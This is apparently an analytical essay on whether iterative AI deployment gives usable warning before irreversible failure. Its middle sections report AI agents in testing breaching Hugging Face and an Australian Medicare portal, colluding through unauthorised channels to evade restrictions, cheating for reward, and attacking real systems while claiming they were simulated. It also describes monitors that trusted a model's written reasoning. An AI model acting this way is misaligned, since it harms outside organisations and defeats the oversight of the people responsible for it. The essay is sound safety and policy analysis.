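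Removing GPT-4o may not have ended the problem either. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026, say he asked ChatGPT on 30 March about ending his life, more than six weeks after the model's removal. They allege that OpenAI never alerted them, as LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports.

OpenAI has contested responsibility in the earlier case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, and attributed any harm to his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed suits accusing the company of making unfounded claims about safety. Those allegations are also unproven.

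If the families are right, the April rollback, however fast, removed the most obvious symptom but left a more basic fault that OpenAI had failed to find. If OpenAI is right, the deaths are much weaker evidence about its ability to repair its models. Courts may take years to settle this, so developers can't rely on litigation to learn what to fix before the next release. Even if the families win, the failure would count as recoverable for society, because the harm was limited and OpenAI could correct later models, although damages can't reverse the deaths.

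### Published weights

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o because ChatGPT's users reached the model through the company's servers. A developer loses this control once it publishes a model's weights or they leak, because it can't recall the copies people have made. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and people can retrain the old one to weaken its safeguards. Commenting on the GPT-4o episode, Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that OpenAI couldn't have rolled back an open-source model.

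Publishing a model's weights has benefits. Outside researchers can study them in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow, and users can keep a model they like after its developer stops supporting it. But a developer that publishes weights has to be right about the dangers beforehand, including dangers from modifications that nobody has tried yet. It therefore makes sense to publish weights last, after the developer has learned what it can from hosted use. Some economic models of AI adoption also account for whether society can reverse it.

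Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't make every failure reversible. An AI agent (a system that takes actions on a computer by itself) can damage other people's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, and switching the agent off doesn't repair the damage.

### Powers to correct a released model

OpenAI improvised parts of its response in April 2025. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) had proposed that developers prepare for such events the way cybersecurity teams do. Its framework has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up.

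The corrections vary in severity. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), summarising the proposal, lists restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing a feature, forbidding some uses and shutting the model down. It adds that developers need to set thresholds for these measures and monitor their models continuously. A developer will be tempted to wait for more evidence if its only remedy is a shutdown, or if it hasn't decided in advance what should trigger a correction. Before the April launch, OpenAI had a warning from its testers but no rule that such a warning should stop a release.

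O'Brien and his co-authors also discussed what discourages companies from making corrections. A correction can harm the company that makes it, and companies face coordination problems. For example, a developer that withdraws a popular feature may lose customers to a competitor that keeps it.

Most of these powers are now technically available for hosted models, as OpenAI's handling of GPT-3 and GPT-4o showed. Legal powers are less complete. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. According to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report. A duty to report helps with detection but doesn't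 ensure that anyone can stop the system. Nor can a legal power of recall retrieve every copy of a published file.

### Degrees of lost control

Stix and her co-authors wrote *The Loss of Control Playbook* partly because people use "loss of control" for very different events. In the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the term covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That definition could include a programming assistant that wiped a company's production database after its user told it to change nothing. The definition in the International AI Safety Report applies only when people have no clear path to regaining control, which would exclude a case like that.

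The playbook separates loss of control into three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. Recovery stops being possible somewhere between bounded and strict loss of control, though the boundaries are only approximate.

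The degree depends on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI and the process it has already started. If an AI had released a virus, switching it off would not end the epidemic. Stix and colleagues compare interruption to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, which doesn't stand the fallen ones back up. Persistence therefore doesn't measure whether people can repair the harm.

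The April update was perhaps severe for some users, but it wasn't persistent. The playbook's data can't show how often severity and persistence differ. The playbook reviews 130 works, finds 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and estimates the economic cost of the 12 judged concrete enough. It uses that estimate for both severity and persistence, so a scenario that scores high on one automatically scores high on the other. The 12 scenarios range from about $30 billion to $550 trillion, while the playbook's "deviation" category ends at about $1.4 billion. The sample therefore contains no deviations, and it can't show whether small failures tend to precede large ones or how often people would contain them.

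Permanent loss can also occur while everyone survives. The playbook leaves this out, but Sienicki and Sienicki include permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way of regaining it. They also include a collapse from which civilisation can't recover. They count a worldwide disaster as recoverable if humans keep enough capacity to rebuild and to make their own decisions. They don't require that people rebuild the same institutions.

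### The argument that there is only one attempt

Nick Bostrom, in "Existential Risks" (2002), explained why trial and error can't manage the most extreme dangers. People learned to cope with epidemics, car accidents and dangerous animals by suffering them repeatedly and adjusting. If a disaster destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, it is too late to adjust. Bostrom concluded that people have to anticipate such disasters and act before the first one.

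Bostrom's conclusion is hard to dispute because it follows almost directly from the meaning of extinction. People disagree about whether smaller, survivable errors with AI will come first, and whether those errors will be similar enough to the fatal ones for people to learn from them.

Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" (2022) argues that early failures won't teach developers enough. He says they have to succeed on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system powerful enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He accepts that they can learn from weaker systems. But they can't train a lethal system by letting it kill people and then correcting it, so they have to develop their methods under safe conditions and hope the methods still work under dangerous ones. He thinks people would eventually solve alignment if they could go back and try again after every disaster.

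In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe thoroughly on the ground, but after launch it works in conditions they couldn't fully reproduce, and they can't bring it back for repairs. The comparison explains why competent people with good tests still fail. It fits a long series of AI models less well, since each model runs in much the same world as the last and developers can usually withdraw it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that developers can rely on withdrawal only until the first model that can prevent it.

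Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" (2022). He agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but expected developers to learn a great deal about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He worried about institutions, because nothing would force developers to solve the problem before building more powerful systems.

This seems to me the right way to divide the question, and GPT-4o illustrates both parts. The model had learned to please people at the expense of their interests, and OpenAI could study and correct the fault while the stakes were fairly low. But OpenAI had also launched the model after its own testers expressed doubts. The example doesn't answer Yudkowsky's main concern, because the model wasn't hiding its behaviour and couldn't resist replacement.

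A different reply is that people wouldn't necessarily lose control all at once. Sienicki and Sienicki separate a catastrophe into stages: a hazardous process has effects in the world, spreads, continues despite attempts to stop it, and then prevents recovery. Each transition needs its own explanation, and blocking an essential one reduces the risk from that route. To cause extinction, even a very large disaster would have to reach dispersed populations living in different circumstances. Evidence that AI can do serious harm therefore doesn't show that the harm could be permanent.

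Supporters of the one-attempt argument can accept all of these stages and still expect one capable adversary to defeat several defences at once. A system that could break into a power grid might also be able to stop the people trying to repair it. A gradual loss of control isn't necessarily easier to reverse than a sudden one. If people hand over decisions a little at a time, there may be no single event that alarms them enough to take the decisions back.

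Yudkowsky's side argues that learning from release must eventually fail. This requires that some system will become impossible to stop before developers recognise the danger, and that methods which worked on its predecessors will fail on it. The other side needs dangerous behaviour to appear while people can still stop it, corrections to carry over to stronger systems, and developers to use the time they have. None of these premises is a probability of catastrophe, but that probability matters more once someone accepts that a failure could be permanent. If each release carried an independent 1 percent chance of an irrecoverable failure, 20 releases would carry about an 18 percent chance of at least one, unless lessons from early releases lowered the risk of later ones.

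The one-attempt argument also applies before public release. A system that can escape its developer's control might do so during training or internal use, so withholding it from the public wouldn't necessarily make the first attempt safer. Someone who accepts the argument could still support releasing weak models, because practice is most valuable before the attempt that has to succeed. They would also want developers to stop before building models so strong that withdrawing them might fail.

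## Whether early failures give usable warning

Developers who intend to stop before they build a model they can't withdraw need a sign that they are getting close. Supporters of iterative deployment expect smaller failures to provide it. A failure works as a warning only if it happens before any irreversible harm and people notice it, interpret it correctly, and change what they do. For example, OpenAI's testers noticed that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o felt wrong, but the company released it anyway.

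Most of the time there is no visible failure, and developers have to decide how much comfort to take from that.

### How much a quiet year is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company's AI systems are seriously dangerous, and a year then passes without a serious incident. She thinks a quiet year is 90 percent likely if the systems are safe, since even safe systems have accidents. To apply the rule, she also has to estimate how likely a quiet year is if they are dangerous.

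Suppose she says 30 percent. Out of 1,000 imaginary companies in this position, 800 have safe systems, and 720 of those have a quiet year. The other 200 have dangerous systems, and 60 of those have a quiet year. So 60 of the 780 quiet companies are dangerous, and her estimate falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent. If she says 85 percent instead, 170 of the 200 dangerous companies have a quiet year. Her estimate is then 170 out of 890, or about 19 percent, so she has learned almost nothing. As a formula:

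P(danger | quiet) = 0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8 × 0.9)

Here q is the chance of a quiet year if the systems are dangerous.

Her starting figure is the same in both cases, and only her belief about how dangerous systems behave has changed. Much of the dispute about whether failures resemble each other is about q. When Soares conceded that good behaviour by weak models doesn't count against his view, he was in effect setting q at 90 percent, which would leave the estimate at 20 percent however many quiet years passed. Someone who expects dangerous tendencies to appear early, while models are still bad at hiding them, would set q much lower.

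A serious incident can be much stronger evidence about whether AI systems are dangerous than a year without one. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the systems are dangerous, and that dangerous systems cause a serious incident in one year out of 20, while safe ones do so in one year out of 1,000. A year without an incident lowers the chance that the systems are dangerous to about 19 percent, but a single incident raises it to about 93 percent. Developers who expect failures to be rare should therefore take little reassurance from a year without incidents and be ready to respond strongly if one occurs.

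Several quiet years are stronger evidence than one only if each year adds something separate. If it does, and q is 30 percent, a second quiet year would lower the estimate to about 3 percent. But if dangerous systems stay quiet because they are waiting for a better opportunity, the second year is quiet for the same reason as the first and adds very little evidence.

### Why quiet can mislead

Anything that keeps dangerous systems from failing visibly raises q. One cause is that some failures are too rare for tests to reveal. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. At that rate, a developer that ran 1,000 tests would have about a 4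 percent chance of seeing at least one case. The rate is only a rough guide, because four of the six runs repeated the same test and the review later turned out to have missed some records.

A publicly released product with hundreds of millions of users will expose rare faults that no test of ordinary size would, but users may also stop looking for them. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that each satisfactory use makes people rely on a system a little more, whether or not it deserves their trust, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct misplaced trust. A doctor who has checked 200 accurate summaries may not check the next one. Some failures also make errors harder to notice, as when a company keeps a human reviewer but gives her too little time to disagree with the machine. The essay has illustrative graphs but no measurements,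 though the mechanism it describes is plausible.

Poor reporting also keeps failures out of the public record. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations whose systems its models had entered, and neither had noticed. The company later found a fourth case, from January 2026, and an OpenAI agent gained access to Australian government files in June. The public did not learn of any of these events before 30 July. Anyone who thought there were few failures in the first half of 2026 was relying on what companies had looked for and disclosed.

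Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers usually worry that a model will behave well only during tests, which would make good test results nearly worthless. The reverse happened in Anthropic's most worrying case, where Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that they were simulated. Anthropic later re-ran the model from points in the record, varying the evidence that the systems were real. The model still attacked when the signs were clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In one simulated version of such a test, it was willing to take severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

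That looks like an improvement, but the newer models took harmful action only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the results apply to real systems. If a model recognises a test, the results could make it look safer or more dangerous than it is, and the developer may not know which.

A model's written reasoning, which is already becoming less dependable at OpenAI, can also mislead developers. One set of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's written claim that nothing was real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also reports that a fraction of the company's training runs had accidentally trained on this reasoning, which the company tries hard to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its thinking.

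### OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in tests of several models, and the one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had several earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel in late May, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed the tests. The leaders of that response didn't know how much the agents were communicating with each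 other.

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, more than six weeks after the first sighting. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI made the connection the next day, told Hugging Face and disclosed its role on 21 July.

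People inside OpenAI noticed the early signs but misread them. They saw a technical fault in a shared service and repaired it, but missed that the company's agents were cooperating to get around their restrictions. OpenAI found further evidence in its training records only afterwards. During one run, agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and some had earned rewards by cheating.

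OpenAI had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning, but wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate after the breach, when it already knew what to look for, so the estimate may be too optimistic. Even if it is right, a day's warning is short compared with the six weeks in which people had the evidence and didn't understand it.

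In response, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it meant to deploy, and moved staff to security and safety work. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and some other research was slowly resuming. OpenAI said that month that a significant number of workloads involving Astra, its next major model, were also paused until they met a new security standard. The company now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, staff could let a test continue while they were still unsure what was happening.

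US state officials also responded. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents.

### Anthropic's breaches

Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure. It started on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified three incidents by the next. It notified, or tried to notify, the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The company moved quickly once it looked, but the earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and it didn't discover the January incident until August, when staff found records that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as severe.

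Anthropic revised its interpretation of the incidents more than its count of them. Its July report described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and the models seemed to believe that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. The later assessment concluded that the models had acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that would have required them to stop. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had said.

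A misconfigured test is about as likely whether a company's models are safe or dangerous, so it should barely change a reader's estimate of the probability that they are dangerous. A model is more likely to justify an attack in its reasoning and carry on with it if the company's models are dangerous. If that behavior is twice as likely from dangerous models as from safe ones, an estimate of 20 percent should rise to about 33 percent. A reader who stopped at the July report would have raised the estimate too little.

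In its first report, Anthropic also found it somewhat encouraging that the newest of the three models had stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. When researchers re-ran that model from points in the record, it continued the attack in most cases, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Some of the evidence supports the view that failures resemble each other. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults in earlier models and described them in its published safety reports. It called the incidents more serious instances of known problems, not a new kind of misalignment. But its checks before release had not shown that the problems were this severe. Developers who can predict what kind of failure comes next may still badly misjudge how severe it will be.

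Anthropic had also acted on smaller warnings. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of cheating, and in April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of those tasks as faulty and fixed them before reinstating them. The company suspects this work prevented worse incidents, which is possible but hard to verify. It also found that staff had dismissed some correct alarms as false, and that in its security work it had largely overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the July incidents occurred.

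After those incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own cybersecurity tests, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed both kinds of test under new rules, along with most of the training, but some high-risk training tasks remained on hold.

### The Medicare access and Australia's response

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent running an unreleased model during an evaluation gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August, while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face incident. It notified the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event, by writing to a publicly listed email address (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public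 glare*, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the access two weeks later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he criticised the company's delay and said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

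Kwon said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training tests, and that this had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That hack happened in the week before the hearing, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI had therefore become much faster at detecting and reporting such events, but more than two months after the Hugging Face incident it still hadn't prevented them all.

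On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned in September. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, the government said it would create an AI safety regulator and is considering six obligations for AI companies, including prompt incident reporting and independent model assessment. Officials will also consider a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable measures to prevent harm by their models.

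These are still plans. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says the published review creates no new duty to report and sets no starting date. OpenAI probably won't face penalties for the June access. Federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

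### Failures that happened before release

These failures all arose in testing rather than in public use of a product, so they are poor evidence that developers must release systems to learn about harm. OpenAI and Anthropic learned a great deal from their own records, and Anthropic also deliberately reproduced part of the problem without putting anyone outside the company at risk. It trained a model on 80 tasks it knew a model could cheat on, then placed the model in simulated scenarios. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other simulated systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models misbehaved less.

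Public release might have hidden the fault, because developers turn off some safeguards during these tests to measure what a model can do, and turn them on for customers. OpenAI found that its normal ChatGPT set-up could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic said the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the company's three main incidents. Ordinary users would therefore rarely have seen this behaviour, however many there were.

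A supporter of iterative deployment could reply that contact with outsiders still helped, since Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did, and OpenAI's public account led Anthropic to search its own records. This is a good argument for publishing failures but a weaker one for releasing models, because a company can disclose the failures of a system that nobody outside can use.

The incidents are stronger evidence that withholding a model from release doesn't keep it contained. OpenAI had no plans to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and the agents reached outsiders anyway. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of its most dangerous class of models "irrespective of deployment plans", but the company applied stronger protections to its customers' use of AI than to its own experiments. A company that withheld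 every model but kept testing in this way would run the same risk, perhaps for longer and with stronger models.

Someone who favours holding back can answer that the failures came from careless testing, which developers can fix. Anthropic believes its breaches wouldn't have occurred if its partner had sealed the tests off from the internet as intended. This is reasonable, but it makes safety depend on isolation and monitoring, which a company needs whether or not it releases anything. OpenAI's agents also escaped an environment that the company had tested and believed secure. People who expect stronger models to escape even better isolation have a reason to prefer a pause on development.

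### When disasters change policy

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events". These are sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Such events can push a problem up the political agenda, but what follows depends heavily on whether organised groups are ready to press for change. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 helped end a long deadlock in the US Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

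The Medicare access fits this definition badly, because OpenAI knew about it weeks before anyone in Australia did. The harm was small, and Albanese called the incident minor. But it involved a public institution that Australians value, and the government had already announced an office to coordinate AI regulation, so there were officials whose job was to respond. The size of a political reaction may therefore depend less on the harm than on who suffers it and which proposals already exist. That is mildly encouraging for people who hope small failures will be enough to prompt a reaction, though a worse incident with no visible victim might get less attention.

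Near misses often make people less cautious. In experiments published in 2012, Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people tended to take fewer precautions after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster avoided, but more if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Anthropic was initially encouraged by the model that stopped its attack, and OpenAI repaired the fault in early July and resumed testing. Both reactions resemble those of people who see a near miss as a disaster avoided.

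*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which organisations knew about a danger and didn't act. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the shuttle's seals could fail. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process that obscured such concerns the "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation gradually accepts warning signs as routine. People discounted early incidents with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that injured and killed patients in the 1980s, because they were overconfident in its design. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself, so they would not endorse every use of these lessons. But the cases are relevant to iterative deployment, because each uneventful release after a warning sign makes that sign look more normal.

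Mengesha (2026) nonetheless writes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that many researchers think stricter and more costly measures will become politically feasible only after harmful incidents or near misses. Mengesha relies on another work for this and doesn't say how many researchers hold the view. If they are right, a developer that prevents every small failure might also delay the laws that would prevent a large one. This is an uncomfortable argument for tolerating small failures, and it works only if governments respond to the right ones in time.

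Mengesha doubts that companies and governments will be ready to respond to early failures. AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and include little about how companies and governments would act together if it failed. Nuclear regulators and health authorities developed common procedures over decades of practice, but AI failures may come too quickly and do too much harm for institutions to learn in the same way. Mengesha therefore proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios. Officials could then find gaps between the plans before an emergency. Companies have reason to resist because a published plan limits their freedom to change course, and nobody has yet tested whether such plans would work in an emergency.

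Australia's experience supports part of this argument. OpenAI used a general email address partly because its staff treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. An agreed procedure would have told them whom to notify and how soon. The government announced its plans almost five months after the June breach. At the pace Anthropic estimated, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete more than doubled in that time.

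## Whether society adapts by living with each release

People outside government also have to adapt to new AI systems. Users have to learn what a system gets wrong, network defenders have to repair the weaknesses it can find, and schools and firms have to change how they set and check work. Supporters of iterative deployment expect people to adapt through exposure. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that society "finds ways to co-evolve with the technology".

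Public release matters more to some of these groups than to others. Users probably need it most, because people learn a tool's limits by running into them, though they could practise on an older model if its mistakes were similar. Network defenders can use early access to find and repair flaws before the public release. A school could redesign its exams once it knew what the next model could do, but few would before their students had it. Legislators can learn a lot from a private demonstration, but they will feel little pressure to act if voters have never seen the system.

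### Adapting before a system spreads

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability without changing which abilities exist or how far they have spread. It describes a chain of events in which a developer creates an ability, the ability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions on development and release act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three.

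Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff in order to steal secret documents. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), and plant false documents among the real ones so that a successful theft does less damage (remedy).

Society adapts by repeating a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. Only some of the information for this cycle comes from public use, because developers can also test a model before release and monitor a limited group of users. Bernardi and colleagues note that two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to harden infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread, so the agencies were acting on a forecast.

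Exposure alone may also achieve little. British pedestrians met cars every day, but deaths later fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, as well as people taking more care. Society took decades to act on the harms of smoking after they were widely understood. Some adaptation happens by default, but Bernardi and colleagues think it usually needs deliberate effort.

Mengesha argues that organisations are likely to prepare too little for AI failures. Everyone benefits from the preparation but only a few organisations pay for it, so each has an incentive to leave it to others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current efforts at resilience (the capacity to withstand harm, recover and adapt) are "uneven and largely untested".

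People also disagree about what counts as success. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a tension between coping, which preserves an existing system, and adaptation, which may require changing it. A school that returns to handwritten exams has coped with chatbots, but it may still be teaching skills that its students no longer need.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that the best AI models keep getting more expensive to train, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A government that wanted to keep such an ability scarce forever would have to monitor a growing number of people, with declining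 success.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner proposes that society use the "adaptation buffer", the period between an ability's appearance in the best models and its arrival everywhere else, to prepare. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new abilities private for a while, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. In the meantime, power companies can improve their security and health authorities can stockpile protective equipment. Toner warns that the buffer might be too short if AI advances very quickly. She is also much less hopeful about this strategy for AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of that problem.

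The condition for success is that adaptation finishes before the ability becomes widely available:

A < B

Here A is the time needed to adapt and B is the length of the buffer, both counted from when people first recognise the ability. Epoch AI estimates that models with published weights trail the best closed models by about four months in general ability, though the lag in a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. Anthropic expected a longer buffer for hacking, predicting in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would match the hacking ability of its Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

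The speed of adaptation is easiest to measure in software repair, where the figures vary widely. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) reports two studies that IBM and Red Hat cited. One found that serious flaws in applications took an average of about 55 days to fix, well within four months. The other found that flaws in components that companies had taken from elsewhere had a half-life of 358 days, meaning half remained after almost a year. If companies repair the same proportion of the remaining flaws each month, about 79 percent would still be there after four months. The slow repairs matter more than the average because attackers can target companies that haven't finished.

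Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports an estimate from Tuskira, a security vendor, that it takes three to five months to get from a private report of a flaw to an installed fix in a business, a range that falls on both sides of the four-month threshold. Testing alone commonly takes two to six weeks, because a fix can break other software.

Laws usually take much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, about 40 months later, or ten times the four-month buffer. Governments can move faster under powers they already hold. The United States used such powers to launch Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate software repairs, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although launching a programme is only the start of adapting.

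Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would question how much a four-month lag matters. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they make resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks and argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan puts AI's transformative effects decades away and advises policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion". On this view, a hospital or factory that has a powerful model must still reorganise around it, and society can adapt while that happens.

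This argument is convincing for changes that require many organisations to adopt AI. It is less convincing for attacks, because a criminal with a downloaded model doesn't have to wait for anyone else. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* also objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right anyway, since defenders mustn't slow down while their adversaries speed up.

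### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In early April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

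By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. At one bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. By the same date, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Many reports were recent, and some repairs may have gone uncounted. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

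The backlog then grew. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 repairs, about 12 percent. These totals include flaws that other Claude models found. A published repair also protects only the people who install it.

Some of the unrepaired flaws may not be dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws, found 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger and only 217 entries marked as fixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he had received and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. The number of findings therefore overstates what defenders gained, and the danger that remained may have been smaller than the low repair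 rate suggests.

Anthropic's head start over the public was short. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. Later that month it released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards. By then, maintainers had repaired 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 percent, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. The release didn't necessarily end the head start, because the public still lacked the dangerous ability if the safeguards worked.

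Software repairs can endanger people who are slow to install them. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, at about $2,000 each. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026), a Red Hat manager estimated that the largest US companies take roughly 40 days to install a repair, which would give an attacker with a similar model plenty of time.

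So far there has been no clear surge in attacks. Garrity said on Open Source Security's *VulnCheck State of Exploitation* (2026) that recorded flaws had risen sharply in the first half of 2026, but that the number attackers exploited wasn't growing from year to year. Defenders may have kept up, or attackers may have lacked a comparable model. The second explanation would support withholding the model and would provide little evidence about whether society adapts.

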